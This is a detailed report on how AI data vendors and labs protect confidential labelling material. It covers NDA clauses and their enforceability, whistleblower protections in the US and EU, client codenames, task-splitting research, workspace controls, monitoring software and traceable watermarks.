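Apple requires workers to return everything containing confidential information when their work ends and to keep no copies. A freelancer may have copies in a downloads folder, a phone's photos or a chatbot's history, so it makes more sense to require them to delete the copies and sign a confirmation. Apple also forbids workers from entering its information into any AI system without permission, and a data vendor needs this rule even more than Apple does. Workers should be able to keep their contract, payslips and the NDA itself.

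An NDA's remedies are weaker than its text suggests. A vendor can claim damages only for a loss it can prove, and the value of one leaked rubric is hard to prove. A court can order a rival to stop using the rubric, but it can't undo the disclosure to people who have already read it. Judges also decide for themselves whether to grant such an order, even if the NDA says that a breach would cause irreparable harm.

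The quickest remedy for a breach is to remove the worker. *Is Outlier AI a Scam*, a review by the privacy company DeleteMe, reports that Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers, can close an account at any time without notice. Workers also agree to cover Outlier's legal costs if their work leads to claims, which DeleteMe thinks could include claims over breaches of confidentiality. A freelancer who has earned a few thousand dollars can't cover a lab's loss of millions, so a clause like this frightens workers but would recover very little of the money.

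Governing law and forum matter most when the worker lives abroad. A vendor that wins in a California court would have to start a new case to collect in Kenya or India, because neither country has put the US on its list of countries whose judgments qualify for a simplified procedure. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce because all three countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing them, but arbitration can cost more than a low-paid worker could ever repay. In the EU, an employer can generally sue an employee only where the employee lives, and can't use a choice of foreign law to remove the employee's mandatory protections. The simplest arrangement is for the vendor's local company to sign the NDA under local law.

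Speed matters more in the contract between lab and vendor. Scale's version sent disputes to arbitration in San Francisco, but let either side seek a court order over misuse of the services or infringement of intellectual property. Leaked guidelines don't clearly fall into either category. A lab that might need a court order the same day should add breaches of confidentiality to the exception.

### What US law lets workers disclose

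Some disclosures are lawful even if an NDA forbids them. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same protection covers including the secret in a court filing made under seal.

An employer must give notice of this immunity in any contract with an employee about confidential information, or refer there to a policy document it has given them. The statute counts contractors and consultants as employees here, so the duty covers freelance data workers. An employer that omits the notice can't recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from that worker. Exemplary damages can reach twice the ordinary damages when the theft is wilful and malicious. A vendor that proved a $50,000 loss from such theft could therefore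 lose up to $100,000 in exemplary damages, plus its attorney's fees, by omitting the notice. Only the employer loses these remedies, so a lab suing as the owner of the secret could apparently still claim them.

The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that break no law. It mentions trade secret law but not contract claims, so a vendor might still argue that the worker breached the NDA. It also refers to "a Federal, State, or local government official", which probably doesn't include a labour inspector in Nairobi.

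Complaints about pay come under a different law, the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who discuss pay and conditions with one another, whether or not they have a union. A US vendor would struggle to defend using Sama's definition to silence its own employees on those subjects. But the Act excludes independent contractors, who do much of the work. Appen (2021) describes the contributors who perform its services as independent contractors in its customer terms, and HumanSignal, a data-labelling firm, includes an independent contractor agreement in its worker terms. These labels don't determine a worker's legal status, because courts and the labour board look at how much control the company really has. Still, a freelancer would have to establish that they were an employee before getting any protection from the Act.

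Apple goes further than the Act requires. It lets all its contingent workers, including contractors, discuss wages, hours and working conditions, and disclose unlawful acts, without telling Apple first. They should still avoid "unnecessary disclosure" of Apple's secrets when they do so. Apple is a very secretive company, so a data vendor could probably accept the same terms.

### Protection for AI whistleblowers

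Congress hasn't yet passed a whistleblower law written for AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, August 2026) explains that federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that state laws are patchy. A person who warns about a dangerous but legal model may have no protection.

The leading proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The original bill already covered current and former contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors. The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law or a failure to deal with a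 "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights.

The U.S. Senate bill would protect workers who report a problem to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people at their employer with authority over it. The bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker, which for most data workers is the vendor. A freelancer who finds something alarming in a model's outputs and reports it directly to the lab still isn't clearly covered, although the lab is the company that can fix the model.

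In October 2026, three House members introduced a broader bill covering workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026). The bill could apply to AI companies without depending on a definition of AI.

California's SB 53, which is in force, does little for data workers. It forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop "covered employees" from reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the state's AI transparency rules (FindLaw). *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Public.Law). Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

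*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the law does not protect contractors, even though labs often hire them to attack models and find weaknesses. SB 53 also applies only to employment contracts under California law. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A vendor's employee in California can still report a violation of law to the authorities under the state's general whistleblower statute, and New York's whistleblower protections cover contractors.

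### What changes in Europe

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers more people. It protects employees, the self-employed, and people who work for contractors and suppliers, so a freelance annotator is as eligible as a lab's engineer. Someone who properly reports a breach doesn't violate an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary, and no agreement can waive this protection. The directive also allows disclosure to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

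However, the directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection, product safety and, since August 2026, the EU's AI Act. A worker who finds that user conversations contain names the lab promised to remove would probably be protected for reporting it. A complaint about unpaid hours usually doesn't qualify unless national law goes further than the directive, as it does in some countries. A worker in Nairobi would also have trouble using European rules to challenge retaliation by a Kenyan employer.

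The EU Platform Work Directive requires digital labour platforms to give workers a private and secure way to contact one another and their representatives. Platforms must not read or monitor those conversations. The rule covers platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, as many data vendors probably do. It includes self-employed workers and applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

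Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It binds vendors only through those national laws, so a vendor has to check the law in each country where its workers live. Vendors should in any case remove clauses that forbid workers to contact each other. The ban on monitoring is more awkward for security staff, because a vendor that scans its project chat for leaked guidelines can't scan the private channel and has to rely on the NDA there.

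### Whether the threat deters anyone

A worker will fear a lawsuit only if they expect the vendor to identify them, sue and collect. The offer letter for one of Sama's moderators set pay at 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month including an allowance, or about $460 at the exchange rate that Tighanimine and colleagues use. A year's pay is roughly $5,500, which would pay for only a few days of a commercial lawyer's time. A vendor might still sue to make an example of someone, but it would lose money and attract the publicity that the NDA was meant to prevent.

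An American cardiologist is easier to deter because the vendor knows their real name, they have assets and a professional reputation, and a US court has jurisdiction over them. NDAs are therefore likely to work best on expert marketplaces, where labs need them most.

Fear of a broad NDA will also probably deter workers from complaining about pay under their own names long before it deters the secret sale of a rubric to a rival, which is the more serious breach. A worker who complains openly is easy to identify and earns nothing from it, while the seller is paid for the risk and expects not to be caught.

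Employees of AI labs have complained about NDAs too. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, describes a chilling effect from AI companies' alleged use of restrictive NDAs on people who want to go to the government. According to Sayidali and colleagues, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Those employees had far more money and public attention than a moderator on a short contract.

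Even so, labs shouldn't give up NDAs. An NDA supports a trade secret claim. Honest workers can also learn from it what they mustn't post, and most people who leak by accident are presumably honest. Both benefits depend on the NDA being clear and the worker having a copy, but neither requires it to stop workers from discussing pay, injuries or harm.

### A narrower clause

A worker's NDA for a data project could say something like this:

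> 1. Keep the project materials secret. These are the guidelines, prompts, model answers, scoring rubrics, model outputs and user conversations that you see or write on the project, and the client's identity unless we tell you it is public.
> 2. Do not copy project materials outside the project's systems or enter them into an AI tool we have not approved. When you leave, delete any copies within seven days and confirm that you have.
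> 3. These duties end two years after your last task. They continue for user conversations, and for documents marked "long-term secret" as long as those stay secret.
> 4. You may discuss your pay, hours, workload, contract and health with anyone. You may tell a doctor or therapist what you have seen if the work is affecting you.
> 5. You may share project materials with a lawyer or a public authority in any country, in confidence, to get advice or to report a danger or a suspected breach of law. You do not need our permission and do not have to tell us.
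> 6. You may report safety or security problems directly to the client at the address below.
> 7. The client may enforce this agreement. Keep the copy we gave you.

The vendor would add the section 1833(b) notice and have a local lawyer check the rest, including whether local law gives workers further rights to speak publicly. The vendor should also provide the text in a language the worker reads well.

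Letting workers discuss their pay does give rivals some information. If a few cardiologists post that a project pays them $200 an hour, a rival learns that someone is buying cardiology expertise and roughly what it costs. But vendors already advertise the rate for many of these jobs, and workers who can't discuss a pay cut are more likely to develop the kind of grievance that leads to leaks.

Paragraph 6 probably benefits the lab most. Without it, a worker who notices that anyone can open the guidelines folder may tell a supervisor who has reasons to keep it quiet, or tell nobody. If the project hides the client's name, a law firm or an outside hotline can receive the reports and pass them on.

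## Hiding the client and the purpose of a task

Vendors use NDAs to restrict what workers disclose, and they also try to limit what workers know. They give projects codenames, remove signs of the client from documents, and split the work so that no worker sees much of it.

### How codenames work

A codename replaces the client's name wherever a worker might see it, such as in the task queue, the guidelines and the chat channel. Projects on Scale AI's Remotasks site in 2023 included Crab Generation, Whale Segment, Woodland Gyro and Pillbox Bratwurst (Dzieza, *AI Is a Lot of Work*, 2023).

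These names look like words that software drew at random. Random selection is the safest method, because people tend to choose names that fit. Stagecraft, for example, suits work in which people write in character. Xylophone shares an unusual first letter with its client, xAI, whose project at Scale was exposed in the leak covered by TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Both matches may be coincidences, but outsiders can learn nothing from a random name even when it happens to fit.

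The list that links codenames to clients should stay with the few people who need it, such as account managers and whoever sends the invoices. The vendor's codename should also differ from the lab's internal name for the project, because if both companies used the same name, a leak at either one would identify the project at both.

A codename becomes less useful as more people learn what it stands for. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that more than 5,000 people worked on Musen, a Meta project at Mercor, at its peak. Once one of them connects the name to Meta, anyone who later finds "Musen" in a file name or on a CV can tell whose project it was. Giving each team its own codename would limit the damage, at least until teams compared their guidelines and realized they were working on the same project.

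Some vendors also hide their own names. Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech and Gethybrid.io all appear to belong to Surge AI. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny this to Dzieza, and attributed the secrecy to clients' demands. A worker who doesn't know the vendor can't look up its customers. Mercor doesn't hide its name from workers, but the managers on Katya's project there spoke only of "the client", according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese feature that tells her story in more detail.

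### What else has to go

A codename doesn't hide the client if the rest of the document identifies it. The Scale project files that became readable to outsiders included at least seven confidential manuals for Google. TechRepublic notes that Scale had anonymised its files inconsistently and that some still carried Google's branding. The manuals also discussed specific weaknesses of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so removing the branding alone would not have hidden the client.

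| What gives the client away | Where it appears | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logos and product names | Guidelines, screenshots, example answers | Copy the text into a plain template and search it for every product name |
| File metadata | Author and company fields, comments, version history, the owner's address on an online document | Create a new file from a vendor account instead of sharing the lab's own |
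| Account names | Email addresses of the lab's reviewers, web addresses of its tools | Give the lab's staff accounts on the vendor's systems |
| House style | Phrases that match the lab's published rules or research | Have an editor reword them |
| The model's replies | Its name, its developer, its typical tone | Replace names before workers see the reply; instruct the model not to identify itself |

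The first three mostly require care and a checklist. House style is harder to disguise, because the exact wording of a guideline often matters and changing it may also change what workers do. Workers can also compare the guidelines with the rules that some labs publish for model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

The model is the hardest part to disguise. Software can replace its name with "the assistant" on the worker's screen, as long as the vendor keeps the original reply, because the worker's rating will apply to that version in training. But a filter for names won't catch a link to the developer's website or a familiar way of refusing a request. If the project is about how the model describes itself, the vendor can't use the filter at all.

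### How workers recognise the client

Contractors told Business Insider in 2025 that they could often work out the client behind a codename from the task or the wording of the instructions, and sometimes by asking the chatbot.

The same methods had worked two years earlier. Anna, a worker in Texas, joined a project codenamed Dolphin. When she asked the chatbot its purpose, it produced a link to DeepMind's website, and she later found out that it was Google DeepMind's Sparrow. Several other workers told Dzieza that they had identified their client by asking the model for its company's terms of service. Victor, who worked from Nairobi, had instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he was probably training ChatGPT.

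A chatbot's answer about who developed it isn't proof, because models trained on text from other chatbots sometimes name the wrong developer. But workers can combine the answer with other clues. On a later project, Katya rated real conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She could have compared that with what she knew about which chatbots are popular there. On Project Lily, the notes on what ChatGPT remembers about some users make the client fairly obvious.

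Workers don't need many clues to identify the client, because few companies buy this kind of work. Suppose six labs are equally likely to be the client, and a worker notices a phrase that is four times as likely to come from one of them as from any of the others. The probability that this lab is the client rises from 17% to 44%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 76%, and a third to 93%.

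Only one worker has to identify the client, since the others can hear about it in a chat. Anna's project had a Slack room of 1,500 people. A lab should probably assume that the workers on a chatbot project of that size know who it is. The codename may still hide the client's name from people outside the project who see an invoice, a CV or a stray file name.

Hiding the purpose works better for simple labelling than for language work, where the task itself often reveals the purpose. Victor once spent 36 hours straight marking elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds without knowing why. By contrast, Chordus, a Meta project at Mercor, was meant to teach models to check their answers against several internet sources, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry* (2026). People could hardly have done that work without noticing its purpose. Business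 Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Handshake simply told its Stagecraft freelancers that their data would help "map economically relevant tasks and evaluate the model's capabilities".

### Showing workers only a fragment

Task splitting limits how much material each worker sees, and so how much they can disclose even if they know who the client is. Each worker gets either a small share of the items or only parts of the items. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) recommends breaking up large tasks and giving the pieces to different workers to protect a client's intellectual property. It describes technical measures of this kind as hard to subvert but also hard to deploy. Some vendors sell task splitting as a service. ScaleHub's *Is crowdsourcing a safe option for processing sensitive information?* describes "snippeting",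 in which the company cuts forms into pieces so that workers type in details without seeing the document they came from.

Researchers developed most of the technical methods between 2014 and 2020, for photographs, forms and recordings. Kajino, Baba and Kashima (2014), in *Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing*, tested a method called instance clipping. Their workers had to find heads in photographs without learning what the people in them were doing. The method has four steps:

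1. Choose a small target area and ask whether it contains part of a head.
2. Cut out a larger square that includes the target, then shift the square by half its width and cut again. This usually gives four overlapping fragments.
3. Send each fragment to a randomly chosen worker.
4. Combine the answers, for instance by majority vote.

The fragments overlap so that a head cut in half in one is usually whole in another.

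Kajino and colleagues defined two measures, which compare probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Write *I* for the item, *R* for the worker's answer and *S* for the secret, here the activity in the photograph. Let *p* be the distribution when workers see whole items and *p′* the distribution when they see fragments. Then, averaging over items:

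- Task information loss = average of KL( *p*(*R* | *I*) ‖ *p′*(*R* | *I*) )
- Privacy information gain = average of KL( *p′*(*S* | *I*) ‖ *p′*(*S*) )

The loss is small if people give much the same answers from fragments as from whole photographs, and the gain is small if their guesses about the secret hardly depend on which photograph the fragment came from. With ten equally common activities, the gain is zero if the fragments reveal nothing about the activity, and about 3.3 bits if every worker guesses every activity correctly. Confident wrong guesses also count towards the gain, because Kajino and colleagues considered that a false belief about someone can harm them too.

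The experiment used 500 photographs, scaled to fit within 500 by 500 pixels, and squares from 50 to 300 pixels wide. Above 100 pixels, the task information loss hardly changed, so larger squares didn't help people find heads, while the privacy information gain kept rising. A square of around 100 pixels was therefore a good compromise for this task.

The method suits tasks that a worker can do from a small part of the item, when learning the secret would take much more of it. Kajino and colleagues suggest transcribing a meeting as another example, since a typist can transcribe a few words without learning what the meeting was about.

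### Revealing detail in stages

Fragments of one fixed size don't work well when nobody knows how large the sensitive detail is. A piece small enough to hide someone's identity may also be too small for a worker to recognise as part of a face. The system in *CrowdMask* (Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) showed workers progressively larger pieces of a picture. It first cut the picture into 16 segments and asked three workers about each one. It masked whatever they marked as sensitive, then cut the masked picture into 6 larger segments for new workers, and finally into 3.

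The idea depends on people being able to recognise a face before they can tell whose it is. Everyone who saw a fifth of a face knew it was a face. Other workers saw all or part of a face and then had to pick out the same person from six photographs. About 60% succeeded after seeing the whole face, but only 13% after seeing one of three segments. Guessing would give 17%, so the segments apparently didn't help, although the 13% seems to rest on only about 15 answers.

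When half the workers had to agree before the system masked a segment, the three stages together caught 94.8% of the sensitive segments. Using the smallest segments alone caught 62.0%. Only 38.2% of what the system masked was sensitive, but in a separate test 90% of workers could still answer the question that went with a masked picture. Masking worked best when the instructions included the final purpose of the task, which vendors often withhold.

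Kaur and colleagues put the cost at $3.25 a picture. This looks too low, because 25 segments at their average price of 15 cents come to $3.75, or $11.25 if three workers see each segment. At $11.25 each, 10,000 pictures would cost $112,500 before the actual task began.

Later, in *Privacy-Preserving Face Redaction Using Crowdsourcing*, Alshaibani, Carrell and colleagues started with heavily blurred images and sharpened them in stages, so that workers could cover faces before the people became identifiable. In *Show Me More!*, Kumavat and Quinn let workers who annotate police and surveillance video guide how much the filter hides.

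The most natural use for labs is cleaning user data. Kaur and colleagues were working on a version for text. On Project Lily, a first pass over short extracts might catch some of the personal details that OpenAI's filter misses, but more people would see at least part of each conversation.

### Keeping the pieces apart

Splitting fails if the people who hold the pieces put them back together. Kaur and colleagues concede that enough colluding workers could probably rebuild a picture, but argue that workers tend to side with the client against such attacks.

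Workers also share information for innocent reasons. Victor used WhatsApp groups to tell others about good tasks, and held video calls to show them how to do new ones. Another Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he ran multiple accounts in multiple countries. If one person has ten accounts, software that splits a document among workers may give that person ten pieces of it.

Celis, Reddy and Singh (2016), in *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks*, looked for ways to assign the pieces so that sharing reveals as little as possible. They first defined functions that measure how much private information a given assignment leaks. They then designed assignment methods for three settings:

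- **Push:** the client decides who gets each piece. Their method had zero privacy loss.
- **Pull:** workers choose their own tasks. Some loss remains, but they proved limits on it.
- **Tug of War:** a compromise that gives both sides some choice. It provably did better than pull, and the loss didn't grow with the number of tasks, even when workers colluded.

They also tested the methods on simulated and real collusion networks, where the results were better than the guarantees.

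Letting workers pick tasks from a queue, which is similar to pull, is risky when friends alert each other to new work, because they may all take pieces of the same items within a few minutes. A vendor could reduce the risk by sending the pieces of each item to workers in different countries or recruitment batches, who are less likely to know each other.

*Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) estimates from workers' answers how likely each pair is to collude, and considers this when selecting workers. This could catch people who copy each other's mistakes, but it would probably miss two careful workers who answer independently and then send their screenshots to the same journalist.

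### What ten workers can collect

If a project divides 10,000 items evenly among 50 workers, with no overlap, each worker sees 200 items, or 2% of the total. Ten workers could pool their items and have 2,000, or 20%. But every worker has read the complete guidelines, so one worker could leak as much about the instructions as ten could.

Vendors often have several people label the same item to check quality. If three randomly chosen workers label each item, the project needs 150 workers at the same workload per person.

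| Workers who pool their material | Share of items, one worker per item | Share of items, three workers per item | Share of guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 19% | 100% |
| 25 | 50% | 42% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 71% | 100% |

Ten workers see about the same share of the items whether each item goes to one worker or to three, but using three workers per item triples the number of people who might leak.

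Cutting up the items protects them much better. Say the vendor cuts each item into four pieces and gives them to four different workers, chosen at random from 200. Each worker still handles about 200 pieces. Kajino and colleagues count a coalition as successful on an item if it gets at least two of the pieces. For *n* pieces, *N* workers and a coalition of *J*, the probability is

1 − C(*N* − *J*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) − *J* · C(*N* − *J*, *n* − 1) / C(*N*, *n*)

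where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 4 pieces, 200 workers and a coalition of ten, this comes to about 1.3%. Kajino and colleagues call the risk negligible when the workforce is large enough compared with the coalition, and for a single item it is small. Across 10,000 items, though, the coalition would get two or more pieces of about 130 of them. It would almost certainly not get all four pieces of any item.

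On a large project, the difference in leak risk between items and instructions is even greater. With 3,000 workers and the 0.1% chance of leaking used earlier, the lab should expect about three leakers. If each worker has 200 separate items, those three would hold only 0.1% of the dataset, but the instructions would still have a 95% chance of leaking.

Reviewers weaken the protection because they see other people's work. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of the 10,000 items sees as much as five ordinary workers, and two such reviewers could match the coalition of ten. The vendor's project managers may be able to open everything. A vendor that splits tasks among workers should therefore also limit what reviewers and project managers can search and export.

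### Why the instructions stay exposed

Splitting the guidelines too would make labelling less consistent, because workers need common rules. The guide for labelling clothes that Dzieza worked from had grown to 43 printed pages, with separate rulings on reflections, flippers and suitcases. If half the workers never saw the rule on reflections, they would label mirrors differently from the others.

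A vendor can still divide guidelines by subject. If the guidelines had a short common part and eight specialist chapters, and each worker read the common part and one chapter, one leaker would reveal an eighth of the specialist rules. Ten leakers with randomly assigned chapters would reveal about 74% of them on average, compared with roughly 20% of the items. A small group can cover most of the chapters because there are far fewer chapters than items.

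Another option is to divide the guidelines by criterion, so that one worker judges accuracy and another judges tone. Each worker would need only part of the rules, but with five criteria, five people would see each item instead of one. Dividing them may be worthwhile if the rules are more sensitive than the items.

Under either approach, workers can still infer rules from their own tasks, especially if the tasks come with rubrics or corrected answers. If a rule affects 1% of items, someone with 200 randomly chosen items has an 87% chance of seeing it applied at least once. For a rule that affects 5%, the chance is over 99.99%. Workers may not recognise every rule they see, but someone who sees 2% of a dataset can learn much more than 2% of what the lab is trying to do.

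Administrative documents can also reveal the scope of a project that has been split among contractors. A Stagecraft freelancer who writes tasks about soil science would normally learn about only one occupation. But Business Insider found that Handshake sent contractors a 439-row spreadsheet of the project's occupations, from commercial pilots to fine artists, which showed how broad the project was. Handshake could have sent each contractor only the row that applied to them.

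### Work that cannot be split

Much of the work that labs now buy is neither local nor easy to cut up.

| Work | Can someone do it from a fragment? | What splitting can do |
|---|---|---|
| Marking objects in a photograph | Usually | Cut up the items and spread the pieces |
| Typing in a form or transcribing audio | Usually | Same, though someone has to reassemble the text |
| Comparing two short replies | No, but the item is small | Limit how many items each worker sees |
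| Rating a long conversation | No | Same |
| Writing an expert prompt, answer and rubric | No | Same |

In a long conversation, the right answer at the end may depend on something the user mentioned at the start. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the third message and asks for a recipe in the thirtieth, a rater who sees only the last few messages might approve a dangerous reply. A summary of the earlier messages could help, but whoever writes it has to read the whole conversation and might not know that the allergy would matter.

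Expert problems are even harder to divide. In one Stagecraft example, a theatre employee needs a payroll spreadsheet for local musicians, based on an excerpt from the musicians' union agreement. The person writing the prompt has to understand the agreement, the job and the spreadsheet together. Separate experts could write the prompt, the ideal answer and the rubric, but the answer writer would need the prompt, and the rubric writer would usually want both the prompt and the answer. The rubric writer would then see the whole task, and the vendor would have to pay three experts to read the same agreement.

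Expert work has some protection because it is slow, so each person sees few of the tasks. On Katya's first project, each task took several hours, according to 科技迷M. A specialist who works six hours a week and needs three hours per task would finish about 25 in three months. On a project with 300 such people, that is about 0.3% of the tasks, though each one would include a complete prompt, answer and rubric.

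## Locking down the workspace and tracing copies

If workers have to see a whole task, the vendor can still make it hard for them to take a copy away, and can mark the material so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever took it. How easily a worker can copy something depends mostly on where the work happens. Vendors have roughly four options, listed in the table starting with the weakest.

| What the worker tries | Browser tool with a login | Managed laptop | Virtual desktop | Supervised room without phones |
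|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying text | Works | Works in approved programs; software can block pasting elsewhere | Works inside the remote computer only | Works, but the text has nowhere to go |
| Downloading a file | Works for most of what the page shows | Works, but the vendor can block USB drives and uploads | File stays on the server | File stays on the room's network |
| Taking a screenshot | Works | The vendor can disable or record it | Often works on the worker's own computer | The vendor can disable or record it |
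| Photographing the screen | Works | Works | Works | A guard or camera should catch it |

### From a browser to a guarded room

A browser tool has to send text to the worker's computer to display it, so the worker in effect has a copy. The page can disable right-clicking and text selection, but anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can still read and copy the text. A web page also cannot reliably block the computer's screenshot function. The login still keeps strangers out and shows which account opened what.

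Mercor's experts usually work on their own Windows or Mac computers. They may use several, but can log time on only one at a time. Mercor adds monitoring software that records only while a timer is running, so a worker can stop the timer before copying the guidelines, unless the project's tools open only when the timer is on.

The vendor administers a managed laptop, so it can disable USB drives, limit which programs and websites open, check what a worker pastes or uploads, and wipe the laptop remotely. OpenAI asks for much of this in its stricter terms, which also forbid using personal email, storage or messaging for confidential data. These controls are good at stopping careless leaks, such as pasting a task into an outside chatbot, but they can't stop a worker from photographing the screen with a phone.

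With a virtual desktop, the worker sees a picture of a remote computer's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Files stay on the server if the administrator turns off the shared clipboard, shared drives, printing and USB, which connect the two machines. The remote computer also needs restricted internet access, or the worker can open personal email on it and send files out. This restriction gets in the way of many data projects, which require people to search the web. Chordus, Meta's project on checking answers against several internet sources, could not have worked with a short list of approved sites.

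A virtual desktop appears on the worker's own screen, so the worker's computer can usually capture it. Some virtual desktop programs blank these captures, but the worker can still photograph the screen with a phone. Software now extracts text from photographs very accurately, so a photograph of a document is nearly as good as the file. At five seconds a page, photographing the 43-page clothing guide that Dzieza worked from would take less than four minutes, while photographing 10,000 task items at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours. A virtual desktop therefore protects a large dataset much better than it protects the guidelines.

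Only the supervised room deals with phones. Google requires some outsourcing suppliers to have a clean room, which must ban all personal electronic devices and have a network separate from the supplier's other networks. Google can ask for camera images and entry records, but the supplier has to keep the entry records for only 45 days, half the minimum Google sets for access logs. Glasses with hidden cameras are a newer problem, because a guard can't reasonably ask people to work without their glasses.

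Workers can also memorise what they see, and a search at the door won't find it. Someone who remembers three rules from each shift knows 60 after four working weeks. None of the four set-ups stops workers from guessing who the client is or using what they have learned on a rival's project. The set-ups also control only how workers reach the material. In 2025, anyone with the link could open Scale AI's client documents, and putting the annotators in a guarded room would not have prevented that.

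### Identity checks

An NDA binds the person who signed it, and a log records what an account did, so both lose much of their value if someone else uses the signer's account.

Mercor allows one account per person, in the person's legal name, and reviews activity for impersonation and account sharing. Since 17 July 2026 it has also blocked sign-ins through VPNs and proxies, which hide where a connection comes from. The block also applies to Slack and Google Workspace, and Mercor grants no individual exceptions. It affects iCloud Private Relay, an Apple feature that is on by default for many subscribers. People whose project requires a VPN have to sign in without it and then switch it on.

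This makes it harder to rent an account to someone in another country. It won't stop a renter who lives in the same town or who routes the connection through an accomplice's home. A face check at sign-up shows only who opened the account, not who is working today. Repeating the check at random times is stronger, but the account holder can still pass it for a renter working in the same room.

### What monitoring software records

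Mercor requires workers on nearly every contract to use a program called Insightful. While the timer runs, Insightful takes "a small number of screenshots per hour" and collects signals about the worker's activity. Mercor says it does not access workers' files, applications or personal data unless they open them while the timer is running. Screenshots include whatever is on the screen at that time.

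The monitoring seems mainly intended to stop people charging for work they haven't done. Insightful claims in its marketing that Mercor saves "up to $9 million per week in workforce fraud". This is a seller's upper figure, and it doesn't measure leaks. Mercor lists sharing project content outside approved channels among the things it reviews, but screenshots are a poor way to detect it. If the program takes six an hour at random moments (Mercor doesn't give the number) and copying a document into a personal email takes 30 seconds, the chance that a screenshot catches the copying is about 5%. Screenshots would also miss someone photographing the screen with a phone.

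Other monitoring programs record keystrokes or use the webcam. Mercor's policy mentions neither, although its "activity signals" could include some measure of typing. A keystroke log can show that a worker pasted an answer instead of writing it. A webcam may show a phone in front of the screen, unless the worker holds it to one side.

These recordings are also new copies of the work. If 2,000 people each work ten hours a week, six screenshots an hour make 120,000 a week, many of them showing guidelines, prompts and rubrics. A keystroke log would contain each prompt as the expert wrote it. The lab may have required a virtual desktop to keep its files off workers' computers, while a monitoring company stores pictures of the same files. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that lawsuits over the Mercor breach allege it exposed screenshots of contractors' computers.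 A lab should ask where the recordings go and who can open them, get the vendor to delete them within weeks, and treat the monitoring company as a subcontractor.

Session logs are less intrusive and probably more useful against leaks. They record which account opened which document and when, but not the content. If each task takes an expert three hours, an account that opens 30 tasks in one afternoon stands out. Reviewers open many tasks as part of their job, so they need a separate alert threshold, or most alerts will be about them.

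### Marks that survive copying

A vendor that can't prevent a copy may still be able to trace it. The simplest method is a visible watermark that shows the worker's name or account number faintly across the screen. It is probably most useful as a reminder to workers that a photo of the screen can identify them, because anyone who remembers the watermark can crop or blur it.

Hidden marks are changes to the line spacing, the wording or the brightness of a few pixels. How well each type works depends on how the material leaves the workspace.

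| Mark | Copied text | Screenshot or photo | Text typed out again | Summary in other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible name | Lost | Survives unless someone crops or blurs it | Lost | Lost |
| Invisible characters in the text | Usually survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Spacing or pixel pattern | Lost | Often survives a screenshot, less often a photo | Lost | Lost |
| Wording | Survives | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost |
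| Invented detail | Survives | Survives | Survives | May survive |

The last row is a form of decoy. A vendor could add a fictional contact person to the guidelines and give each team a different name. If the name appears in a newspaper or a rival's documents, the vendor knows which team's copy leaked. The invented detail must be something nobody acts on. An invented labelling rule would be easier to recognise later, but workers would follow it and spoil the data.

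A decoy file is a tempting document that the vendor puts where nobody has a reason to open it, with an alert if someone does. Decoys cost almost nothing and can reveal an intruder who is searching through folders. They provide weaker evidence against a worker, since someone who opens a file called "Pay rates for next year" most likely just wants to know next year's pay.

### How wording identifies a copy

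Suppose the guidelines have ten places where either of two wordings would do, such as "for example" or "for instance". Each place doubles the number of possible versions, so ten places give 2^10 = 1,024. A vendor with 1,000 workers could give everyone a different version and keep a list of who has which.

If the whole document leaks, the ten wordings identify one worker. If a newspaper prints only a paragraph containing two of the ten places, it matches the copies of about 250 workers. A two-word quotation, such as Cox's "appropriately warm" from a Project Lily guide, may contain no marked place.

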